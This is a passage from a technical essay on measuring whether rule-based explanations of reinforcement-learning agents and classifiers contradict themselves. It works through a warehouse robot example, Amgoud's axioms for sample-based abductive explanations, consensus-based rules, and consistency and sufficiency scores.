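The reward score is a percentage of the largest absolute reward in each task, and higher (less negative) scores are better. In MountainCar, −100 means the car never reached the top.

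On average over the tasks, the first repair removed about two fifths of the duplicates without lowering F1, and in MountainCar it reduced duplicates and raised F1. These experiments therefore don't show that improving coherence requires lowering fidelity. However, pursuing fidelity alone can add duplicates, since the F1-raising repair nearly doubled them in MountainCar.

This may be due to how the rules resolve conflicts. When a condition appears under two actions, the rules assign the more frequent action, so only the states with the other action become errors. One duplicated condition with four such states causes four errors, while three duplicated conditions with one such state each cause three in total. A search for higher F1 therefore favours the explanation with three duplicates.

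The lower reward after the first repair is weak evidence for any conclusion. For the same unrepaired explanations with six levels, the paper gives an average reward score of −34.7 in one table and −31.70 in another, perhaps because the scores were normalised differently. This gap is nearly as large as the drop after the repair. Reward also depends heavily on the states in which the rules give wrong actions, since a few wrong actions at critical moments were enough to spoil an episode in CartPole and LunarLander.

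The antenna results give a clearer view of how far the measures can diverge:

| Explanation of the antenna agent | Duplicated conditions | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, two levels | 0.00 | 72.02 | 60.17 | 10.54 |
| Summarizer, two levels, duplicate-reducing repair | 2.30 | 70.43 | 59.34 | 10.88 |
| Summarizer, six levels, F1-raising repair | 0.00 | 80.17 | 70.74 | 10.10 |
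| Summarizer, six levels, no repair | 0.00 | 78.86 | 69.50 | 9.94 |
| The agent itself | – | – | – | 11.08 |

The rules with the most duplicates and the lowest fidelity earned 98 percent of the agent's reward, more than any other set. The most faithful rules earned 91 percent. An operator who wants to replace the agent with readable rules might reasonably choose the first set, but it describes the agent's behavior least accurately of the four. In the table, adding levels also appears to reduce duplicates more than the repair, which still left 2.3 duplicates at two levels.

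### Zero duplicates and many disputed states

The older method produced fewer duplicated conditions than the summarizer, so it is more coherent by this measure. With two levels, it had 1.9 duplicates against the summarizer's 2.3 in LunarLander, and none against 3.7 on the antenna task. Part of the difference is probably due to the older method merging conditions before it prints them, which can hide a shared condition without resolving the conflict. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and testing it would require counting the shared conditions before merging.

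However, the published accuracy implies that the older method's explanations contained many conflicts. The conditions for each action cover every recorded state in which the agent took that action. If the rules give the wrong action for a recorded state, that state must therefore meet conditions for both the right action and the wrong one, and those for the wrong action must have at least as much total weight. Every error thus occurs in a state where the statements conflict by naming two different actions. On the antenna task, accuracy was 72 percent, so the statements conflicted in at least 28 percent of the recorded states, even though the duplicate count was zero. In LunarLander, accuracy was 42.8 percent, so they conflicted in at least 57 percent of the states.

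These are lower limits. In the warehouse example, the rules make four errors but the sentences conflict on ten states, because in the other six the rules happen to give the correct one of the two actions.

As the inclusion threshold rose from 10 to 70 and then to 100 percent, the summarizer's average number of duplicates fell from 4.4 to 3.1 and then to 1.5, and the share of uncovered states fell from 14.2 percent to zero. The threshold of 100 percent gave the fewest duplicates but also by far the worst F1, at 42.6 percent, compared with 54.4 percent at a threshold of 70 percent.

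Terra and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the infrequent states are outliers. The warehouse table suggests how outliers could lower both numbers. When rare states stay in a cluster, more predicates vary within it and drop out of its condition. The resulting broader conditions are less likely to be identical and more likely to overlap. The number of conditions stayed at 15.9 throughout, so having fewer conditions does not explain the decrease in duplicates.

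With full inclusion, each action's conditions again cover all of its recorded states, so every error is a disputed state. Accuracy was 63.1 percent, so at this setting, which had the fewest duplicates, the statements contradicted one another in at least 36.9 percent of the recorded states on average. The same calculation can't show whether conflicts were rarer at lower thresholds, because some errors there come from states that the conditions for the right action leave out.

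Classifiers made of if-then rules also contain many conditions that overlap without being identical. Siala and colleagues checked rule sets from two widely available learning programs, Orange and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different outcomes, about 50 percent could apply to the same case in Orange's rule sets and 99 percent in Boomer's. Boomer combines overlapping rules on purpose to improve accuracy, so its figure is of little use for judging explanations meant for people. Orange's figure is more relevant; its rules had at most about three conditions each, and rules that leave out most features will often overlap.

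### Counting disputed states instead

A more direct measure is the share of recorded states for which the explanation names more than one action:

E_conflict = (1/|S|) · |{s ∈ S : s meets a condition in C^a and a condition in C^b for some a ≠ b}|

For the pair "battery low" and "aisle blocked", the share of disputed states is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. It stays at 10 percent if the explanation lists the shared combination separately under both actions, whereas the number of duplicates rises from zero to one. The share also reflects the harm done by the repair with two levels, rising from 10 to 55 percent while the duplicate count stayed at one. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because applying the extracted rules already requires finding all the conditions each state meets before adding up the weights.

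The closest precedent is the overlap score of Lakkaraju and colleagues, but for explanations of an agent it seems better not to count overlaps between rules that agree. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* argues that overlapping rules with compatible predictions do no harm, and tests this by picking one of the overlapping rules at random and measuring how much worse the predictions become. That test would be too lenient for the warehouse sentences. Choosing at random in the ten disputed states gives an expected 95 correct actions out of 100, barely below the 96 with the weights, but an operator still has two answers to choose from in a tenth of the states.

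Counting states also shows how often a conflict comes up in practice. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) makes the related point that a measure of inconsistency in company rules has to keep facts and rules apart. The two warehouse sentences could both stay in a rule book for years without causing trouble, because how much their conflict matters depends on how often a robot with a low battery meets a blocked aisle.

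A count of recorded states misses conflicts in situations that nobody has recorded, so a pairwise check of the conditions is also needed. This takes little computation for the summarizer, because an explanation with 21 conditions has at most 210 pairs. Two conditions can apply together unless they specify mutually exclusive levels of the same feature. Even for Orange's rule sets, which had 175 rules on average, Siala and colleagues' solver found all the conflicting pairs in a little over a minute on average, excluding the sets that exceeded their one-hour limit.

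Coverage needs to be reported with both numbers, since an explanation can have zero conflicts because it leaves out the disputed states, as in the first row of the warehouse table. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) describes the opposite problem with decision trees, whose paths never overlap but have to cover the entire dataset, which may be unrealistic. On about 33,000 health records, Lakkaraju and colleagues reduced overlap to between 1 and 2 percent while their rules still covered 95 to 98 percent of cases.

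Lakkaraju and colleagues also showed 33 people one of three explanations each of a neural network that diagnosed depression, and asked them five questions about how the network would behave. Those who saw the rules that Lakkaraju and colleagues had generated answered 94.5 percent correctly and took 160 seconds on average. Those who saw a decision list, a chain of rules in which each applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, answered 83.7 percent correctly and took 369 seconds. A decision list has no overlap, but its readers have to work through the earlier rules to find out when a later one applies. The study is small, with about eleven people per explanation, and the explanations differed in more than their overlap. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people always predict best from the explanation with the fewest conflicts.

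## Why explanations drawn from a sample can contradict each other

Many of the conflicts so far arose because at least one statement was wrong about some recorded states. But two explanations can also conflict when both are right about every recorded state, as in the week when no warehouse robot with a low battery met a blocked aisle. Leila Amgoud, a computer scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, and several co-authors have worked out when this happens and what must be given up to prevent it.

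Their papers are about classifiers, which assign each case to one of several classes. A deterministic policy similarly assigns an action to each state, so the warehouse robot can serve as the example. Applying the results to agents is still an inference, and whether it holds depends on how the policy chooses its actions and how the record describes the states.

### Sufficient feature values

An abductive explanation names feature values that are sufficient for a decision. "The bank refused the loan because the client is unemployed" is one if the bank would refuse every unemployed client. To make this exact, treat a state x as a set of feature values, such as "battery high" and "aisle blocked", and write κ(x) for the action taken in it. A set of values E is a weak abductive explanation of κ(x) if

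- E ⊆ x, and
- every state y with E ⊆ y has κ(y) = κ(x).

"Weak" means that E may contain values it doesn't need. If E needs every one of its values to be sufficient, it is an abductive explanation in the full sense.

Whether an explanation holds in "every state" depends on which states are included. Amgoud (2021), in *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, calls an explanation absolute if it holds over the whole feature space (all combinations of feature values) and plausible if it comes from only part of that space.

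Absolute explanations of different actions cannot conflict, because both would have to be correct in any state where both apply, and a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. Explanations drawn from a sample can conflict because they are checked only against the sampled states, which may not include a state where both apply. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a mouse classified as a mammal because it feeds its young milk and an eagle classified as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

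People still use samples because checking an explanation over the whole feature space takes too much computation. For an opaque model, it requires trying every combination of the features the explanation leaves out, which is over a billion states for 30 binary features. Checking the explanation against a sample takes one pass through the recorded states.

The table below shows the robot's incomplete record and one state that arrives later.

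| Battery | Aisle | Action | When recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | clear | recharge | first week |
| high | blocked | wait | first week |
| high | clear | go forward | first week |
| low | blocked | recharge | later |

After the first week, "aisle blocked" is sufficient for waiting and "battery low" is sufficient for recharging. In the fourth state, the aisle is blocked and the battery is low, and the robot recharges. "Aisle blocked" is therefore no longer sufficient for waiting, and the shortest valid explanation becomes "battery high and aisle blocked". If the robot had waited in that state, "battery low" would no longer have been sufficient for recharging.

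### Four axioms that clash

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), Amgoud and Ben-Naim listed ten desirable properties, or axioms, for explanations of whole classes. For an agent, such an explanation answers a question like "when do you wait?" They proved that methods using the whole feature space can satisfy one of these axioms, coherence, but that methods drawing minimal sufficient reasons from a sample violate it.

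In 2024, Amgoud and colleagues drew up a similar list for explanations of single decisions. An explainer is a method that returns a set of explanations L(x) for each state x in a sample D. These are the axioms that matter most here, with E standing for any explanation in L(x):

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation describes the state it explains. | E ⊆ x |
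| Validity | It fits no recorded state with a different action. | no y ∈ D has E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
| Success | Every recorded state has an explanation. | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Coherence | Explanations of different actions never fit the same state. | if κ(x) ≠ κ(x′) and E′ ∈ L(x′), then E ∪ E′ gives some feature two values |
| Irreducibility | An explanation contains nothing superfluous. | for every value l in E, some y ∈ D has E∖{l} ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |
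| Completeness | The explainer omits no valid explanation. | if E ⊆ x and E ∉ L(x), some y ∈ D has E ⊆ y and κ(y) ≠ κ(x) |

In *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (2023), Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier had already proved that no explainer that draws abductive explanations from a sample can guarantee both Success and Coherence. The result actually involves three properties, because their definition of an explanation includes minimality, which the 2024 paper lists separately as Irreducibility.

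Three states are enough to prove that such explanations can contradict each other, and the example in the 2024 paper has the same pattern as the robot's first week. "Battery high" is not sufficient to explain why the robot waited, because it also went forward with a high battery. "Aisle blocked" is sufficient, and so is "battery high and aisle blocked", but the second violates Irreducibility because the battery condition is superfluous. The explainer must therefore return "aisle blocked" to satisfy Success. The same reasoning leaves only "battery low" for the state where the robot recharged. These two explanations conflict when a robot with a low battery meets a blocked aisle, because one implies waiting and the other recharging.

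Completeness clashes with Coherence even without Irreducibility, because it forces the explainer to return "aisle blocked" and "battery low" along with the longer versions.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every sample, but some samples cause no problem. Once the record includes the fourth state, it contains every possible state, and the minimal explanations no longer conflict.

### Leaving some decisions unexplained

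One response is to keep Coherence and give up Success. The 2023 paper does this with argumentation theory, which studies how to choose among conflicting claims. Here, an argument consists of a class and a minimal set of feature values that is sufficient for that class in the sample. Two arguments attack each other if they support different classes and can apply to the same case.

The method looks for stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the set. It then selects some of these sets, such as those with the most arguments or those that cover the most cases, and keeps only the arguments that all the selected sets share.

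The robot's first week gives three arguments. The ones for waiting and recharging attack each other, and nothing attacks the one for going forward ("battery high and aisle clear"). Each of the two stable extensions contains the going-forward argument and one of the other two. The extensions tie on the number of arguments, cases and classes, so only the going-forward argument, the only one in both, is kept, and an operator who asks why the robot waited gets no answer.

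Amgoud and colleagues measured how common such attacks are on five datasets, including ones on loans and on criminal reoffending. For each dataset, they built the whole feature space, drew random samples from it, and counted the arguments that no other argument attacked.

| Share of all possible cases in the sample (%) | Arguments without an attack, lowest to highest dataset (%) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0 to 0.02 |
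| 50 | 0.04 to 3.48 |
| 75 | 2.84 to 16.39 |
| 93.75 | 38.96 to 66.66 |
| 100 | 100 |

When the sample contained half of all possible cases, at least 96 percent of the explanations conflicted with another. The researchers caution that real cases may occupy only a small part of the feature space, so many of these conflicts might never come up.

Keeping only unattacked arguments explained no cases in any dataset. Selecting the largest extensions, those with the most arguments, explained 40 to 60 percent of cases. The figure was 14 to 96 percent when selecting the extensions that covered the most cases. The low end of that range, even though the rule maximises coverage, is probably because several extensions tied and had few arguments in common.

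### Accepting longer explanations

In their 2024 paper, Amgoud and colleagues give up Irreducibility instead. They argue that laws granting a right to an explanation favour keeping Success, and that the need to avoid erroneous explanations favours keeping Coherence. If explanations may contain superfluous values, explaining each state by its full description always satisfies both. Two different states differ in at least one feature, so their full descriptions never fit the same state. Amgoud and colleagues call this the trivial explainer and dismiss it as uninformative.

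To find better solutions, they define an envelope as a set of weak abductive explanations in which no two conflict and every recorded state has at least one. They prove that an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Success and Coherence exactly when its explanations form an envelope. These are three of the envelopes for the robot's first week, all of which explain going forward by "battery high and aisle clear":

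| I waited because | I recharged because | What follows for a low battery and a blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| battery high and aisle blocked | battery low and aisle clear | nothing |
| aisle blocked | battery low and aisle clear | wait |
| battery high and aisle blocked | battery low | recharge |

At most one of the two explanations can be short, and shortening either one means guessing about an unrecorded state. The paper similarly proves that for every envelope, there is a classifier that agrees with the original on the sample and for which all the envelope's explanations hold over the whole feature space. So a coherent set of explanations is correct for some policy that fits the record, but the robot may be following a different policy.

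The irrefutable explainer keeps only the weak explanations that conflict with no other weak explanation from the sample. For the robot, this gives the first row of the table. The surrogate explainer trains a decision tree that reproduces every recorded decision and then explains the tree over the whole feature space. The shortest explanations are those in the third row if the tree tests the battery first, and those in the second row if it tests the aisle first. Both explainers run in polynomial time.

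Irrefutable explanations can be much longer than minimal ones. One of the paper's examples uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. The minimal explanations are that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and that a crow is a bird because it has feathers. These conflict because they would put an animal with both features in two classes, although no animal in the data has both. An irrefutable explanation for the antelope needs 14 of the 16 features, including that it has four legs and a tail and isn't venomous. The tree explains the antelope by "gives milk" and the crow by "has feathers and gives no milk". These explanations are short and coherent, but the tree would classify a feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal only because it tests for milk first.

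"Irrefutable" is also a misleading name. Suppose the robot's record contains only two cases, both with clear aisles. The robot went forward when its battery was high and recharged when its battery was low. "Battery high" is then an irrefutable explanation of going forward, since nothing in the record conflicts with it. It is still false, because the robot waits when its battery is high and the aisle is blocked. The 2023 paper counts arguments without an attack as correct explanations, but they can be false for the same reason.

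New data can also remove an irrefutable explanation without contradicting it. For example, if the sample gains a state in which the robot has a low battery, meets a blocked aisle and recharges, "aisle blocked" becomes a possible explanation of recharging. This conflicts with "battery high" as an explanation of going forward, so the explainer removes "battery high", even though the robot went forward in every recorded state with a high battery.

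### Claiming only what the record contains

Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (2026), address this lack of coherence by looking for explanations that no later case can contradict. They start from the full descriptions of the recorded cases and shorten them with the consensus operation, a rule from propositional logic. The rule removes a feature once every possible value of that feature leads to the same class. If the robot recharges when its battery is low, whether the aisle is clear or blocked, "battery low" is enough of an explanation. Removing a feature with three levels requires an explanation for each level.

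Suppose feature f can take the values v₁ to vₖ, and for each value vⱼ there is an explanation of the same class that consists of "f = vⱼ" and some other feature values Γⱼ. The rule combines Γ₁ to Γₖ into a new explanation without f, provided they do not assign two different values to any other feature.

One can test for a consensus-based explanation by counting. E passes if the record contains every possible state that E covers, all with the same class:

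|{y ∈ D : E ⊆ y and κ(y) = κ(x)}| = ∏ v(f), over all features f not in E

Here v(f) is the number of values that feature f can take, and D contains each state only once. "Battery low" covers two possible states. The robot encounters only one of them in its first week, so the explanation has to remain "battery low and aisle clear" until the robot encounters the fourth state.

Mencía and colleagues prove that consensus-based explanations are the only sample-based explanations that remain valid however the sample grows and that hold over the whole feature space for every classifier that fits the sample. If the sample lacks even one state that an explanation covers, some classifier that fits the sample assigns that state to another class. Coherence then follows from the argument about absolute explanations. Finding all the consensus-based explanations of a case takes polynomial time, whereas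 finding the smallest ordinary abductive explanation from a sample is NP-hard.

The drawback is again that the explanations are long. Leaving out j binary features requires 2ʲ recorded states, so the sample has to double in size for each additional feature omitted.

| Dataset | Distinct cases | Features | Average length of the shortest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo animals | 59 | 16 | 14.98 |
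| Chess positions | 3,196 | 36 | 33.68 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 (all possible cases) | 6 | 2.10 |

For the chess positions, even the shortest explanation in the dataset had 31 of the 36 features. Another experiment started with 5 percent of the car ratings and added more at random. The explanations became shorter as the sample grew, but most of the improvement came when the sample was almost complete.

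They therefore propose consensus-based explanations as a check on shorter ones. If the model is available, a few queries can also show whether a feature is indispensable, meaning that it belongs to every correct minimal explanation of a decision. This is the case exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision. For the robot, one could take the state in which it waited, change the battery from high to low, and run the policy on the result. If the robot recharges, "aisle blocked" was not sufficient for waiting. If it waits, "battery low" was not sufficient for recharging. A single query therefore shows that at least one of the two explanations is false, without waiting for a robot with a low battery to meet a blocked aisle.

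### From classifiers to policies

If a policy is deterministic, has discrete actions and always takes the same action in states with the same description, these theorems should apply to it unchanged, with the actions as the classes and the replay data as the sample. The impossibility result holds for explanations of policies because the robot's first week is itself a record of a policy.

Amgoud and colleagues show that Feasibility, Success and Coherence together imply Validity. This theorem also has a consequence for summaries that are only mostly right. If a summary's conditions cover every recorded action, each of its errors is also a conflict. We used a specific case of this reasoning to put the share of disputed states for the antenna agent at 28 percent or more.

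The results do not hold when the predicates are too coarse for the policy. In the robot's full record, ten states share the full description "battery low and aisle blocked", but the robot recharges in six of them and waits in four. These states have no valid explanation, so the trivial explainer fails too.

Mencía and colleagues assume that someone has already resolved such contradictions. If that person replaced the four waiting actions with the more common action, "battery low" would pass the counting test as an explanation of recharging. The method would then guarantee a statement that is false in four recorded states.

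Finer predicates can separate the mixed states, but they make the counting test harder to pass. For the antenna agent with two levels per feature, an explanation that names one of the five features must cover 16 recorded combinations, all with the same action. With seven levels, it must cover 2,401, but the replay data contains only about 10,000 steps, many of which probably repeat combinations.

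Finer predicates do not help when the policy is stochastic. One could instead explain the most probable action, which is a fixed function of the state if ties are always broken the same way. The explanations could then be coherent and correct about that action, but the robot would sometimes take a different one.

Whether explanations conflict also depends on which states are possible, so Cooper and Amgoud define Coherence only over cases that satisfy known constraints, such as that men cannot be pregnant. The counting test of Mencía and colleagues would need the same adjustment, because it requires every combination of values, including those that can never occur. If the warehouse software kept robots with low batteries out of any aisle that could become blocked, "battery low" would never pass the test. But such constraints cannot be inferred from gaps in the replay data, because the policy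 may only have avoided those states so far. A fault or a new warehouse layout could still put a robot in one of them.

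## Testing one explanation against every state it covers

An explanation passes the counting test of Mencía and colleagues only if the record contains every possible state that the explanation covers, and few records are that complete. Lenders have a similar problem. A bank may tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her credit history is under ten years long, but she may know someone with a shorter history who got one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check whether a reason given for one decision also holds for the other cases that the reason covers.

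In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to explain predictions of who would default on a loan, and supplied about 10,000 records with 23 features each. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, responded with a model and rules that summarise its predictions. One rule explains why the model gave a particular applicant a high risk of default. It covers everyone with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73. The model predicted a high risk for all 700 such people in the dataset.

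### Finding a rule without exceptions

The method comes from Rudin and Shaposhnik's *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019; journal version 2023). They call a rule globally consistent if it describes the case it explains and every recorded case that meets the rule has the same prediction. Among these rules, they prefer short ones with large support, meaning that many recorded cases meet them.

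To find the shortest rule, list the properties of the case to be explained. Each property excludes the recorded cases that lack it. The rule needs enough properties to exclude every case with a different prediction. With bₚ = 1 if the rule uses property p and 0 if not, the problem is to minimise

Σₚ bₚ

on the condition that, for every recorded case i with a different prediction,

Σₚ bₚ · 1[case i lacks property p] ≥ 1

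This is the minimum set cover problem, in which one covers a collection of items, here the cases to exclude, with as few sets as possible. The problem is NP-hard in general, but Chen and colleagues solved it for each FICO record in under seven seconds. The rules had fewer than three properties on average.

For the warehouse robot's first week, the method gives the rule "I wait when the aisle is blocked", because the aisle was never blocked in the states where the robot recharged or went forward. In the same way, it gives "I recharge when the battery is low". Both rules are globally consistent in Rudin and Shaposhnik's sense, but they conflict when the aisle is blocked and the battery is low. Amgoud and colleagues proved that minimal reasons drawn from a sample can conflict in this way.

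On the robot's full record, the method gives three longer rules that do not conflict, but it finds no rule for the ten states with a low battery and a blocked aisle, where the robot does not always take the same action. Rudin and Shaposhnik point out that a rule cannot be missing for this reason when one summarises a model's predictions, since a model gives identical cases the same prediction. It can happen for an agent if the predicates describe different states identically.

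A rule with large support is less likely to have exceptions among new cases. If someone had chosen the credit rule before seeing the data, and the 700 people were a random sample of those it covers, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of the people it covers are exceptions. For a rule with ten cases, the limit would be 26 percent. Both figures are too optimistic here, because the algorithm searches through many rules for one that has no exceptions in the data.

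Chen and colleagues measured how much longer rules become when they are chosen for larger support. When they kept each rule as short as possible, 9.7 percent of the rules had support below ten. Choosing the rule with the most support among those of the same length reduced this to 4.7 percent. Allowing up to two more properties reduced it to 0.2 percent, but raised the average length from 2.9 to 4.4.

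Even a rule with no exceptions may give the wrong reason. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" because a rule about the length of people's credit history can be true of a model that doesn't use this feature. The robot that went to the charger because it had no orders left is a similar case.

### Looking for exceptions outside the data

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) define consistency more strictly in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*. They call a rule data-consistent if it has no exceptions in the dataset, and globally consistent only if it has none among all combinations of feature values. By these definitions, the set-cover method guarantees only data consistency.

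The test used Adult, a census dataset, and a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The set-cover method produced rules of which 97.4 percent had an exception somewhere in the feature space. About 87 percent of the rules from Anchors also had one. Anchors is an earlier method that samples artificial cases and accepts a rule if nearly all of them get the same prediction.

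In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made each classifier a single known rule so they could check the answers exactly. When the rule had two components, each a condition such as "income at most 500", Anchors found a rule without exceptions 61.7 percent of the time and the set-cover method 44.6 percent. With six components, the figures were 7.8 and 1.3 percent. The set-cover method does badly because it keeps only the components it needs to exclude recorded cases, and dropping each of the others extends the rule to unrecorded combinations.

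A rule fails if it has one exception anywhere, and many combinations of census features may describe nobody. The 97.4 percent is therefore not the share of applicants the rules would mislead. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate which combinations are realistic.

Checking every combination is usually impossible. One of their datasets has 34 features, so a rule that fixes ten of them leaves 24 free to vary. They instead search for a counterfactual, which here means a case that meets the rule but gets a different prediction. A rule without exceptions must exclude every counterfactual, so it must contain at least one component that the counterfactual violates. This gives a way to build the rule:

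1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Search for a case that meets the rule and gets a different prediction.
3. Add a component that excludes this case.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Suppose the robot waited in front of a blocked aisle with a high battery, but would have recharged if its battery were low. The search starts with an empty rule and might first find that the robot goes forward when the aisle is clear, so it adds "aisle blocked" to the rule. It then keeps the aisle blocked, changes the battery to low, and finds that the robot recharges. Adding "battery high" excludes this state, and the search finds no more counterexamples. It returns "I wait when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked", even if no robot with a low battery has ever met a blocked aisle. Unlike Rudin and Shaposhnik's method, which needs only the recorded predictions, this one has to run the policy on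 new states.

Failing to find an exception to a rule does not prove that none exists. Geng and colleagues tried two versions of their method, and neither returned a rule with a known exception on Adult or on a dataset of credit-card customers. On the FICO data, 9 percent of the rules from one version and 1 percent from the other had exceptions. On a large set of business reviews, the figures were 16 and 23 percent. They attribute these failures to the search program, which sometimes missed a counterfactual that existed.

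### Consistency and sufficiency

An explanation with a few exceptions may still be useful, so it helps to measure how many it has. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two scores for this. Both depend on how often each state occurs in practice. Here f(x) is the action taken in state x, and e(x) is the explanation given for that action.

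- The local consistency of x is the probability that a state given the same explanation as x also has the same action. In symbols, it is Pr(f(x′) = f(x)) over states x′ with e(x′) = e(x).
- The local sufficiency of x is the probability that a state to which the explanation of x applies has the same action, whichever explanation that state received. It is Pr(f(x′) = f(x)) over states x′ that meet e(x).

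Global consistency and global sufficiency are the averages of the local scores over all states. "Consistency" here is therefore a proportion, and it does not measure whether a rule has exceptions outside the data.

In one of their examples, a program classifies a landscape photograph as savannah because it contains a zebra. Consistency compares this photograph with the others for which the program gave the zebra as its reason. Sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, including one for which the program gave a baobab tree as its reason.

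For the warehouse robot, give each of the 100 recorded states the statement for its own action. The 36 recharging states get "battery low", the 24 waiting states get "aisle blocked", and the 40 others get "battery high and aisle clear". All the states with a given explanation have the same action, so consistency is 1. Sufficiency is the average precision of the explanations:

(36 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.8 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 0.916

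The consistency score does not detect the conflict because each state's action determines which explanation it gets. The score compares the six disputed recharging states with other recharging states, and the four disputed waiting states with other waiting states, but never the six with the four. It falls below 1 only if two actions have the same condition as their explanation, so it does not detect other kinds of conflict.

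The table shows both scores for some variations on the record.

| Record and explanations | Consistency | Sufficiency | Disputed recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| full record, "battery low" and "aisle blocked" | 1 | 0.916 | 10 of 100 |
| full record, each combination listed separately | 0.952 | 0.952 | 10 of 100 |
| first week, "battery low" and "aisle blocked" | 1 | 1 | 0 of 90 |
| low battery and blocked aisle five times as common | 1 | 0.770 | 50 of 140 |

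Sufficiency is below 1 in every row with disputed states because every conflict in a recorded state means that at least one explanation is wrong there. If every recorded state has an explanation that applies to it and belongs to the action taken there, then every error is also a conflict, as it was for the antenna agent. In that case, sufficiency is 1 if and only if no two explanations in use conflict in a recorded state.

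The size of the shortfall is less informative. Listing each combination separately raises sufficiency from 0.916 to 0.952, although the same ten states remain in dispute. In the third row, sufficiency is perfect, but the two sentences would still conflict if a robot with a low battery met a blocked aisle.

Something similar happened with real data when Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult dataset earned at most $50,000. Anchors gave the same condition as its explanation for 2,364 people in the test set. The model made the same prediction for all of them, so the explanation's local consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met the condition, and the model predicted a higher income for 389 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95. Anchors explains each prediction with a condition that the person meets, so each of the 389 must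 also meet another condition, which Anchors would give for the higher-income prediction. A stricter setting produced a narrower condition that 1,690 people met, and the model predicted a higher income for 35 of them. Consistency was again 1, and sufficiency rose to 0.98.

### How many states the estimate needs

To estimate either score from a sample of n states, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each state with the others that share its explanation (for consistency) or meet its explanation (for sufficiency). Let Nᵢ be the number of sampled states in state i's comparison group, including state i itself, and Mᵢ the number of those with the same action. The estimate is

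(1/n) · Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

where a state with nothing to compare it with counts as zero. If the robot's 100 states are a sample from a longer record, the estimated sufficiency is 0.913, slightly below 0.916 because no state counts as evidence for itself.

The estimate is unreliable when explanations rarely repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a mean squared error of at most ε is guaranteed with

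n ≥ R · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

where R is the number of different explanations. For the robot's three conditions and a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), this is about 20,500 states, or twice the length of the recordings that Terra and colleagues used.

Fewer cases may be enough in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues used each decision tree as its own explanation, so the true score was 1. A very small sample gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 end points, but for a tree with 2,048 end points it took 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach 0.9. The guarantee also assumes that the states are drawn independently, but consecutive steps in an agent's recording tend to resemble each other.

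If no explanation repeats in a sample, the sample can't be used to estimate an explainer's scores, however large it is. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by comparing two explainers on an infinite set of cases. The first gives every case its own explanation, so both its scores are 1. The second gives each explanation to two cases with opposite predictions, so both its scores are 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely not contain both cases from any pair, so the two explainers look the same.

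An experiment on film reviews showed the practical effect. In it, each explainer highlighted words that were supposed to explain a model's prediction.

| Words highlighted | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| the word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| the first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| all words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting all the words should score 1 by definition, since reviews with identical words get identical verdicts, but it scored 0 because no two reviews in the sample were the same. The trivial explainer, which explains each state by its full description, would also score 0 if the description used raw measurements. Predicates such as "battery low" make the sentences readable, and they also make the scores measurable because they cause explanations to repeat.

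The scores also depend on where the sample comes from. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split the Adult data into two groups, placing people who earned at most $50,000 in the first group with 75 percent probability and everyone else with 25 percent probability. Anchors had the best consistency in the first group but not in the second. A new warehouse layout could change an agent's scores in the same way. In the last row of the robot table, the policy and the sentences are unchanged, but sufficiency drops to 0.77 because the robots more often meet blocked aisles when their batteries are low.

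### Logic programs learned from behaviour

The scores so far measure how often an explanation holds in the states it covers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) instead start from the states in which the agent took an action and check whether the rules account for that action. Inductive logic programming learns if-then rules from examples. Their program receives recorded states, described with predicates that a person chose, and looks for the shortest set of rules that derives the action the agent took in each state and no other action. They define four measures for the resulting rules.

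- The activation rate of an action is the share of the occasions on which the agent took the action for which the rules derive it.
- The feature coverage of a predicate is its share of all the conditions that appear in the rules.
- The syntactic distance between two sets of rules for an action is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B contain the conditions under which each set derives the action. The distance between two whole programs is the average over actions.
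- The semantic distance uses the same formula, but A and B are now what the two programs derive in the same state, and one averages over states.

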